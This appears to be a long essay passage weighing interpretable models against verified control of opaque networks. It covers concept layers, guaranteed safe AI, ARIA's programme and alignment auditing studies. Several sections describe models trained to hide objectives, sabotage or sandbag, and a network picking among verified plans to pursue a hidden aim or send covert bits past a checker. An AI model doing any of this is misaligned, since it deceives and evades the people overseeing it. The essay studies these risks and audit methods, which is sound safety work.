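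Designers can also choose the concepts in advance. In a concept bottleneck model, a network predicts which concepts apply to an input, and a simple formula then calculates the answer from those concepts. The formula is easy to read, but the model cannot use any concept its designers left out. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this limitation as the reason such models often lose accuracy.

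The company Guide Labs has applied a looser version to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. In Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's researchers describe how they assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections", and used it to label over a trillion words and word fragments. They then trained the model to recognise these concepts and to route its predictions through a final layer that adds up three parts:

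final activity = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The unnamed concepts are patterns the model learns for itself. The remainder covers whatever the concepts leave out, and training discourages the model from relying on it. The score for each possible next word is also a sum, so anyone can see how much each concept contributed. Suppose "ballot" scores 9, with 5 from "state elections", 1 from other named concepts, 2.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. If a user switches off "state elections", the score falls to 4.

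Adding a concept layer carries a much smaller penalty than removing connections. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with two to 16 times as much computing. In tests across a thousandfold range of computing, the penalty stayed small and did not grow, while the measures of readability improved. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says that users can suppress or amplify concepts without retraining and that this can replace thousands of safety training examples.

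A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labels could make it look readable even if the labelled concepts had no effect on its decisions. This objection is too strong for the final layer, because every concept's contribution enters the score directly. But the labels can still be misleading. Madsen and colleagues accept that a concept called "sports" could also carry information about gender. A system that screened job applications could then discriminate by gender while its explanation mentioned only sports.

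A bigger limitation is that the concept layer contains only about 4% of the model's weights. The rest form an ordinary opaque network that determines which concepts are active. If Steerling-8B were asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin", the concept layer might show that the answer came from the concept "state capitals", but not whether the model had inferred that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers state that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

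Knowing which topics influenced a model's decision also doesn't reveal what the model predicts. If such a model managed a company's purchasing, it might attribute a decision to "suppliers" and "price negotiation", but the manager would still not know what the model expected the supplier to do, how confident it was or what it was trying to achieve. Steerling-8B is the largest model described here whose designers built in named concepts, but those concepts don't provide the information that matters most for Premise 1.

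### A network of causal models

Some proposals do not put everything into one learned network. The *Gaia Network* would link many small causal models, roughly as the web links pages. Each model would cover one thing, such as a farm or a type of soil, and give the probabilities of different outcomes. Users could ask what would happen if they took a certain action, which is what the decision rule requires. Anyone could publish a model, and users would choose among competing models based on how accurate each model's predictions had been.

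Models would also use one another's results. Suppose a farm wants to know how much carbon a new crop would store in its soil. If the farm has only two measurements, its model would rely mostly on results from similar farms. As the farm collected more measurements, the model would rely more on those. When a forecast was wrong, people could look for the faulty assumption in one small model instead of searching billions of weights.

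The largest demonstration is Fangorn, a land-use system from 2023 that its developers tried with conservation projects in Colombia. Each model covers one piece of land. It combines satellite data with project reports, predicts the land's condition and sometimes recommends what to do. The developers used GPT-4 to turn scientific papers and practical advice into the models' code. They ran out of money before the system was ready for regular use, and had not finished the parts meant to reward good models and filter out bad ones.

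Steven Byrnes asked what the network would add, since developers could already build each tool separately. One of the proposal's authors replied that there would be little or no advantage until many models had joined it. Another said that farmers and investors needed a trustworthy way to measure environmental benefits, and that users of the trial kept asking for a finished version. This suggests that linked causal models can be useful for managing land, but it is little evidence about general ability.

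The design also doesn't guarantee that people could read the resulting system. A model may take any form compatible with the design's rules for handling probabilities, and the system's designers would consider relaxing even those rules. A developer could therefore publish an opaque network as one of the models, and if it made the best predictions, users would have a reason to choose it. Keeping the whole system readable would require an extra rule, which could reduce accuracy.

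### Having AI write the program

A 2024 proposal called constructability would use neural networks to write ordinary code that replaces them. An AI would write code for a task, test it and suggest improvements, and people and other AI systems would review each change before accepting it. Only the reviewed code would be deployed. The proposal allows small specialised networks for tasks that ordinary code handles badly. The goal is many narrow systems that work together instead of one general agent.

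Supporters of readable models point to the chess program Stockfish. Before it adopted a neural network in 2020, programmers improved its rating by more than 700 Elo points while keeping its code about the same length. With that lead, the newer version would score about 98% of the points in a match against the older one. AI systems have also written short scoring functions for training robots, and these worked better than the functions human experts wrote. These examples show that a readable program can improve a great deal without growing much, at least when people can measure success precisely.

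The proposal's own demonstration, a system for recognising one kind of flower in photographs, was much less successful. It divided the task into readable steps. Small networks trained to detect petals and the disk at a flower's centre were combined to detect the flower head, and finally the whole flower. The flower-head detector reached 85% accuracy, but the full system reached at most 79%, compared with 92% for an undivided network of roughly similar size. The full system therefore made more than two and a half times as many errors as the undivided network, and its basic parts were still networks.

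AI has become much better at writing code since 2024, so a new attempt might be more successful. But even good programmers can't write code for something nobody has worked out how to express in code, such as how to recognise a flower from any angle. The proposal's supporters estimate that a person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million. At ten lines of code per concept, coding them all would take 100 million lines, about as many as a computer's operating system.

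Reviewing that much code would be expensive but possible. If each line took ten seconds, 1,000 reviewers working eight hours a day could read all of it in about five weeks. But they could read every line and still miss dangerous interactions between distant parts of the program. Programmers have held contests to hide harmful behaviour in innocent-looking code, and a capable AI could presumably do the same. Strict rules about how the AI may write code and extensive testing would make harmful behaviour harder to hide. Since an opaque network would write the code, reviewers would have to judge the program without trusting its author.

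## Opaque networks inside a system that is checked

People can accept work from an author they don't trust if they can reliably check the work. A developer could treat everything a network produces the same way. The network would stay opaque, but its proposals would take effect only after passing checks run by a separate program.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named a family of such proposals "guaranteed safe AI". Each version has three parts:

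- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs would affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof, or certificate, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

People have to trust these three parts, but the guarantee does not require anyone to interpret the network.

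### A controller for a water tank

Imagine a network that controls the valve filling a town's water tank. Every minute it reads the level x, in centimetres, and proposes an inflow u of 0 to 6 cm. The town uses an amount d, which nobody can predict exactly, but engineers believe it is always between 1 and 4 cm. The world model is

next level = x + u − d, where 0 ≤ u ≤ 6 and 1 ≤ d ≤ 4

The specification is that the level must always stay between 10 cm, below which the pumps take in air, and 100 cm, above which the tank overflows. The verifier therefore accepts a proposal only if the level would stay in this range at both the highest and the lowest demand:

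x + u − 4 ≥ 10 and x + u − 1 ≤ 100

At 98 cm, the largest inflow that passes the check is 3 cm. If the network proposes 5 cm, the system ignores the proposal and follows a simple backup rule, which lets in 4 cm when the level is below 50 cm and nothing otherwise.

Checking one minute at a time is not enough, because the tank might reach a level from which every action breaks the specification. The certificate rules this out with a proof that the backup rule keeps the level in the range whenever it starts there. If the level is between 10 and 50 cm, the rule raises it by at most 3 cm and never lowers it. If the level is between 50 and 100 cm, the rule lowers it by 1 to 4 cm. Either way, the next level is also in the range, so an acceptable action is always available. If the tank starts in the range, it stays there whatever the network proposes.

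Nobody has to know how the network chooses when to fill the tank. The network is still useful because it may have learned to fill it when electricity is cheap, and the backup rule does not take price into account.

Engineers already use certificates of this sort. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe nine control tasks in which a tool must prove that a region contains only safe states and that the system never leaves it. Two to six numbers describe the state in each task. For bigger systems, writing the certificate by hand may be impossible. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann suggests training a network to act as the certificate. Finding a certificate may take an enormous search, but checking it takes much less computation.

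### A valid proof about the wrong tank

Now suppose the valve has worn and lets in an extra 2 cm a minute at every setting. On a quiet night, when the town uses only 1 cm a minute, the level rises by 1 cm a minute even with the valve closed. A tank at 50 cm reaches 100 cm after 50 minutes and then overflows. The backup rule works as designed and the proof is still valid, but the proof assumes that the valve closes fully.

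A monitor that compares the model's predictions with the readings could help. With the valve closed, the model predicts that the level will fall by 1 to 4 cm. If the level rises instead, the monitor can raise an alarm within a minute, which leaves about 49 minutes for someone to shut off the supply. But while the town uses 3 cm a minute or more, the leak looks like slightly lower demand, so the monitor doesn't detect it.

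If engineers included leaks of up to 2 cm in the model from the start, no certificate would exist, because the level might keep rising with the valve closed. They would have to add a drain or show that such leaks cannot happen, which is useful to learn before anyone builds the tank. But each possibility they add to a model makes the guarantee harder to prove, and a model that allows for everything may rule out every action.

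Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A year has 525,600 minutes, so to be 99% confident in the tank for a year, engineers need the model's chance of being wrong in any minute to be below about one in 52 million.

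### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked as intended. The right-hand column applies each level to the tank.

| Level | World model | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, apart from assumptions hidden in the training data | A controller trained on past readings |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A second network that predicts the next level |
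| 2 | A learned program that generates causal models, tested on whether it takes human-made models seriously | A program that proposes equations and should rate the engineers' equation as likely |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | The equation above, after engineers have checked every term |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | The same equation, derived from the physics of water and valves |
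| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that the controller never requests more than 6 cm |

Even Level 4 would not reveal the leak, because nobody can work out from the laws of physics alone whether a particular valve is worn. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people also need facts about the starting conditions. Level 5 has no model that could be wrong, but few useful specifications hold in every possible world. The promise to request at most 6 cm, for example, does not prevent a flood.

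They rank specifications and verifiers similarly. Specifications range from none to a complete statement of everything people might want. Verifiers range from none, through kinds of testing, to a proof short enough for a person to read. One system can also combine levels, for example by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser model of the people it deals with.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, because such a model would itself be an AGI-level system. They suggest listing the things people might do and proving that the system is safe whichever they choose. The tank model does this by allowing any demand from 1 to 4 cm, which works because only the total matters. But a company's suppliers might go bankrupt or commit fraud, and a purchasing agent that had to be safe in every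 such case might never buy anything.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to trust

The clearest success of this approach is in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even integers, has a real part of ½. These zeros are closely related to how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

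Nobody can explain in detail how Claude found the proof, but the proof can still be checked because every step of a Lean proof must follow from definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel enforces these rules and applies them equally to proofs from networks and people. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and note that a proof checker can take only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

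Mathematicians still had to check that the kernel was sound, that the proof added no assumptions, and that the theorem stated in Lean was really the Riemann hypothesis. These checks require far less reading than 17 million lines. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the first.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case. The specification is exact, and no model of the physical world is needed, because a zero of the zeta function is fully determined by its definition, whereas a valve can wear out. A failed proof wastes only computing time, so the network can keep trying, and there is no deadline that would force a proof to be approved. Any valid proof also settles the question, whereas a plan for running a company can satisfy every written rule and still be a bad plan.

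Software is the next best case. If an AI translates a program into another language, for example, the specification can be that both versions always behave the same way. The world model can be fairly small, covering the inputs the program will receive and what an attacker can do. According to Ammann, an American defence programme put formally verified components into real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard, and the components withstood sustained attack by testers. Proving such software correct has historically taken much more effort as systems get larger, but AI could greatly reduce that effort.

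### How large a network can be verified

Engineers sometimes want to prove in advance that a network itself will never do something. The two-unit network from the earlier decision tree example, which outputs max(0, x − 1) + max(0, −x − 1), is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5 when x is between −2 and 2. Each unit outputs at most 1, so the total is at most 2, but this bound is too high to prove the specification. A verifier can then split the inputs at zero. When x is between 0 and 2, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is at most 1. When x is between −2 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is again at most 1, so the network meets the specification.

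The best tools calculate tighter limits than these and make enormous numbers of splits, but the number of splits needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual contest, in which 13 tools competed on 3,618 problems. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million weights, but tools often run out of time, so its inclusion doesn't show that any tool could verify it. Many of the other networks had fewer than 4 million weights, and one for avoiding aircraft collisions had about 13,000. Steerling-8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 58 times as many weights as the largest entry.

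The properties are also narrow. One set of problems uses vision transformers, which have the same basic architecture as language models, with only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. The tool has to prove that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

Another set includes problems closer to chatbots, such as recognizing when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights classifies the list. The tool proves that every list within certain limits gets the right label. The proof doesn't cover the language model, which could turn an unexpected wording into numbers outside those limits.

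Even these proofs depend on a model of the computer that runs the network. In the 2025 contest, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that broke the specification on one computer but not on another, because the two computers rounded numbers slightly differently. The verifiers can also be wrong, and one of the seven in that contest gave 55 incorrect or unsupported answers. The organisers eventually want each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be particularly useful now that AI writes verifiers. Claude did most of the work on the verifier that came second in 2026, over two months.

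A verified network can still fail once it controls a system, because its outputs affect its later inputs. Sasaki et al. (2026) describe a related competition that tests the network and the system together, as the tank example does.

Most supporters of guaranteed safe AI do not plan to verify a large language model directly. Nora Ammann largely agrees that the weights of large models are "completely intractable to reason about" (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). The guarantees instead apply to the formal world model and what happens in it when the system acts.

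### Whether the method works outside mathematics

Andrew Dickson doubts that such guarantees can cover the threats that matter most. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

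Dickson thinks living things are much too complicated to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. Researchers would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

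Ammann replies that a model can be vague as long as it is correct. To show that a virus cannot infect people, researchers could check whether any protein it makes would let it enter a human cell, and reject the sequence if one might. They would not need to predict every symptom. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies, but it would err on the side of safety. In a comment, Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the original paper, proposes an even simpler rule that would let DNA synthesis machines make only sequences on an approved list. The experts who write the list would then make the biological judgments.

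Ammann has the better argument on this point, since the tank model is useful even though it doesn't predict when anyone will take a bath. But a vague model still has to cover every route to harm. For example, a rule about how viruses enter cells would not cover Dickson's case, in which someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a human cell.

Dickson also doesn't expect AI to help much with this work until it is superintelligent, which would be too late. The Riemann proof shows how quickly AI has improved at finding proofs, but Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. Writing the model and the specification is harder, and a proof about prime numbers is little evidence that AI can describe a supply chain correctly. Ammann wants AI to suggest parts of a model and look for cases the model gets wrong, while experts check the result.

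Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general reason for optimism. An AI has to predict the world well to carry out a dangerous plan, so if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model is too. The argument is reasonable, but the model might exist only in the AI's weights, where people couldn't use it to check anything.

Dickson also objects that a proof may describe a different machine from the one the user is dealing with. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which system is answering. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering. These could show that a chip runs the approved program, but they would not detect physical faults such as a worn valve.

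Ammann also says the method suits systems that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people decide to do. In a comment, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters use closed, well-understood systems to argue that the method is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is needed. Hatfield-Dodds calls the agenda "vaporware" and thinks that nobody with a real guarantee would need a monitor. That last point is wrong because, as in the tank example, the monitor checks the assumptions on which the guarantee depends. The objection about scope is much stronger. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but argues that developers who built it instead of general AI could not compete.

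### What ARIA changed, and why

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. According to Ammann, the programme set out in early 2024 to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs before they take effect. The programme would pay for mathematical tools, AI systems trained to use them, and applications.

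In November 2025, shortly before applications for the funding closed, ARIA dropped the plan to train its own AI systems. David Dalrymple, who directed the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon be able to do the work anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for training to the tools and widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and some less formal kinds of knowledge.

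ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. The physical projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to AI than an ordinary chat service. ARIA had planned them on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that events had proved this wrong.

Ammann, who had taken over as director, set out the new plan in May 2026, explaining that the programme had changed because AI had improved faster than expected and countries had become less likely to agree in time on using gatekeepers. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with secure software. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due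 to end in late 2027.

Neither reason involves a failed attempt to model the physical world. Some of the earlier projects continued, including one that interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of their work. Ammann also hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. Still, most of the new money for applications is going to software, where specifications are easiest to state exactly. The programme also no longer depends on persuading the world to put its most powerful AI behind a gatekeeper, the part of the plan that mattered most to the argument against black-box networks.

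The new plan depends more on AI than the old one did, because teams of AI agents would write most of the models and proofs. A small checker can catch a false proof but not a misleading specification. Ammann expects people to focus on checking specifications and assumptions, and lists as an open question how much such work depends on well-behaved AI.

### A predictor with no goals

When engineers cannot write down an equation, the world model has to come from something else. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and is also an author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants to train a system to supply it. He and his colleagues call this system Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use them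 to answer questions, such as how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm. If the risk were too high, the system would block the action.

The method relies on Bayesian probability, which weighs every theory T by how likely it is given the data D:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(T | D) · P(harm | action, T)

Suppose the data make it 99% likely that the tank's valve works and 1% likely that it leaks. An action would be harmless if the valve works but would have a 50% chance of causing a flood if it leaks. Averaged over both theories, the risk of a flood is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. A system that considered only the most likely theory would put the risk at zero. Averaging over theories therefore makes a predictor more cautious when there is little evidence, which is when ordinary networks are often confidently wrong.

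Nobody can do this sum exactly for a real problem, because there are too many theories. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how developers could instead train a large network to produce theories roughly in proportion to their probability. Its estimates should become more accurate with more training. Developers could also favour theories that keep their meaning when someone translates them into ordinary language and back, so that people could read them.

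The theories might then be readable, but their probabilities would still come from an opaque network. If the network gave the leak a probability of 0.001% instead of 1%, the estimated risk of a flood would fall from 0.5% to 0.0005%, and the system might allow the action. Tests on questions with known answers could miss errors like this in unfamiliar situations, where caution matters most. A system without goals should at least be less likely to behave differently during a test.

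In 2025, Bengio founded a nonprofit called LawZero to build Scientist AI. Scientist AI has not displaced the usual approach of building models to work as agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google built the strongest public models of December 2026 this way.

### What the approach concedes

Under the guaranteed safe AI approach, a trustworthy system can have a black box at its core. This contradicts the claim that serious uses require a readable replacement for neural networks, but it is consistent with Worden's proposal to give a readable part of the system a veto over the networks. It also makes Premise 3 less important, because people who can check every output don't need to interpret the network that produced it.

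Whether the approach supports Premise 4 depends on the task. Checking the Riemann proof did not make Claude worse at mathematics. But an agent that manages a company's purchasing would lose a lot of its ability, because the verifier would have to reject any action whose effects the world model could not predict. Developers could have a network learn a broader model, but then people would need a reason to trust that network, which is the original problem.

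A check also leaves the network free to choose among all the actions that pass. If 1,024 plans meet the specification, a network with a harmful hidden aim can pick whichever serves that aim best. It could also use its choice to send a ten-bit message, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so the network can only give that answer or decline to answer. This could work for some calculations, but a company has no single correct purchasing plan.

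For general agents, the most practical use of these methods may be to prove limits on particular kinds of harm. A verified payment system could ensure that an agent never makes a payment above £10,000 without a manager's approval, however the agent works and whatever it is trying to do. It would not stop the agent from making 100 bad purchases at £9,999 each, unless the system also limited the total.

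## What evidence would favour each side

A spending limit works whatever an agent is trying to do, but it doesn't settle whether to trust the agent with everything below the limit. That depends on the four premises, each of which implies something people could observe.

An observation favours one side only if it is more likely if that side is right than if the other side is. For each premise, the table gives one result that would be much more likely if the premise were true and one that would be much more likely if it were false.

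| Premise | Would raise confidence in it | Would lower confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirement | Agents that passed long, realistic tests go on to cause serious harm in kinds of situation nobody tested | Developers forecast rare, serious failures from behaviour alone, and the forecasts hold for years, even for agents doing unfamiliar work |
| 2. The lack | Networks' own accounts of their reasons often fail to predict what they do when someone changes the input | Ordinary training produces networks whose accounts predict this reliably, without added tools |
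| 3. The failure of repair | Auditors who can see a network's internals find no more realistic hidden flaws than auditors who only question it | Auditors predict failures from the internals before anyone has seen them, or repeatedly find flaws that questioning misses |
| 4. The alternative | A readable system matches an opaque one on an open-ended task at the same cost | Well-funded readable systems fall further behind as budgets grow |

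### Evidence that barely discriminates

People on both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising. Higher scores are almost no evidence about Premises 2 and 3, because a network that gets 90% on an exam is no easier to read than one that gets 60%. But they raise the standard a readable system has to meet under Premise 4.

An appealing explanation of one output is also weak evidence, because researchers can often produce one whether or not they understand the network. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* describes a saliency map that seemed to show a network using a bird's outline, eye and beak. The same method gave equally convincing maps for a network with random weights. Even a correct explanation of one output is little evidence of how much of the network's behaviour researchers can explain, since they tend to publish the cases that worked.

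The essay recommends a "fair fight", in which researchers use interpretability to do a practical task and compare the result with the best methods that don't rely on it. It applies this standard to its own example, a technique for stopping a classifier from using gender when it predicts people's professions from their biographies. Deleting the gendered words worked about as well. Barez, Haklay and colleagues similarly want to judge interpretability by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside the field.

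*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that standard machine-learning methods are better suited to problems that people can easily see in a model's behaviour. Those problems are therefore poor tests of interpretability methods, and the most informative tests involve flaws that are hard to find from behaviour alone.

### Predicting failures before anyone sees them

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs. To test this, researchers can study the network's internals, write down what it will do with an input nobody has tried, and then run it on that input. OpenAI's researchers passed a small version of this test when they correctly predicted that their sparse network would miscount brackets in long lists.

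Ordinary networks have been much harder to explain. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used AI agents to find strange behaviour in ordinary conversations and work out its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma model explained a short program and gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the names had caused most of the errors.

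A separate AI then saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials it could use one of three tools that read the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved predictions about either of the two models tested, and this held for predictor AIs from all three companies. The tools' output often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

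This is fairly strong evidence against using those tools for this job. It is weaker evidence against interpretability in general, because the experiment left out methods that trace circuits or alter activations. Altering activations would have come close to running the edited prompt, and the predictor had to guess the result of that run. Some of the effects may also be unpredictable by any method.

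Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict their own responses to edits, which bears on Premise 2. The models improved a lot, but only to about the level of a stronger model that read the same conversations from outside. When one model was trained on a second model's behaviour, it predicted that behaviour as well as the second model did, so the researchers found no sign that models have special access to their own reasons.

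Internal tools can also look better than they are if auditors don't ask the model good questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. In one scenario, a model decides whether to break a safety policy, and its rule might depend on whether anyone is logging its actions. The researchers trained some models to explain their real rule and others to give a false one, and did not train the rest to explain their rule at all. An AI agent saw ten of a model's answers and predicted the others. The table shows how often the agent was right.

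| Explanation the model learned to give | Ten answers only | Answers and the model's explanation | Answers and the best internal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| None | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

The best internal method estimated how strongly each fact in the input affected the answer. Its advantage over asking the model was largest when the model's explanation was false, the case that worries auditors most. Even then, it added less than four percentage points, for rules that used at most four facts. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement.

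### Blind audits

Blind audits test auditors on flaws that another team has planted. The best-known is Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which researchers gave a model the aim of exploiting the automatic scoring used in training and trained it to conceal that aim. Three of the four auditing teams discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Sparse autoencoders were among the methods that helped, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026).

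Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Human auditors also can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents repeated this audit many times. A single agent found the aim in 13% of attempts, and pooling many agents' findings raised that to 42%. Interpretability tools were key to success, but so was a tool for searching the training data, which outside auditors may not have.

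Sheshadri and colleagues compared internal methods with questioning on a much larger scale. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it could make ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if any were correct.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best questioning method, in which another AI wrote many openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Internal tools helped less overall. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

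One model was secretly biased against AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 attempts by conversation, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with better questioning. Because better questioning worked more often, the sparse autoencoder result is not a clear success for interpretability.

However, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now outdated model, and it may have failed to use some good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

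*AuditBench* also contains no clean models, so it can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which the British AI Security Institute included clean models. Two of the five models deliberately underperformed on tests, and the other three were clean but had harmless oddities. The auditors classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three clean ones. Once they were allowed to train the models, they got two right. Methods that read activations looked more promising than questioning the models, but the harmless oddities caused false alarms with these methods too.

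*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 audit at Anthropic, carried out without examining the models' internals. A human working with an automated auditor correctly classified all five models, three saboteurs and two clean ones. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and the automated auditor alone exposed only one of them.

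The most favourable results for internal methods come from narrower tests. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations did at least as well as the best questioning methods on two of three secret-finding tasks. In all six runs, the method in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gave the top rank to the feature for a planted aim, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. But the researchers had planted the aims themselves, and they found the features by comparing text that showed the aim with text that did not. An auditor who didn't know the aim wouldn't know which texts to compare.

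By December 2026, methods that examine a model's internals had helped in some audits, but nobody had shown that they consistently find hidden flaws that good questioning misses.

### How much one audit should change anyone's mind

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that internal methods are good enough to find natural hidden flaws and that they are not. If the methods are good enough, an audit has an 80% chance of success. If they aren't, it has a 40% chance, because auditors can get lucky or find the flaw in some other way. A success is then twice as likely if the methods suffice, so the odds move from one to one to two to one:

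(1 / 1) × (0.8 / 0.4) = 2 / 1

The person should now be 67% confident in the methods. A failure would have moved the odds to one to three (0.2 / 0.6), or 25% confidence.

The planted flaw may also be easier to find than natural ones. Suppose auditors would find an easy flaw 90% of the time, whether or not their methods are adequate for natural flaws. If there is a 50% chance that the planted flaw is easy, the probability of finding it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85% with adequate methods and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65% with inadequate ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3.

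| Chance that the planted flaw was easy | Likelihood ratio of a success | Confidence after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 57% |
| 75% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

Repeating the audit helps less if all the flaws are easy to find for the same reason. Three independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would give odds of eight to one. But if there is a 50% chance that the method of planting flaws made all three easy to find, the odds are only about 1.6 to one.

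Flaws planted for a test may well be easier to find than natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models by several training methods. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared in behaviour about equally often whichever method they used. One activation-reading tool identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average when the researchers had trained it in directly, and 16.3% of the time when the model had learned it from another model's outputs. The rate was 10.8% when they had worked the quirk into part of the original training, which is more like how natural flaws arise.

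One cause, Karvonen and colleagues suggest, is that training a model on a narrow quirk can leave traces unrelated to the current conversation. These traces look out of place, so auditors can spot them. But natural mistakes often come from an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a variable name.

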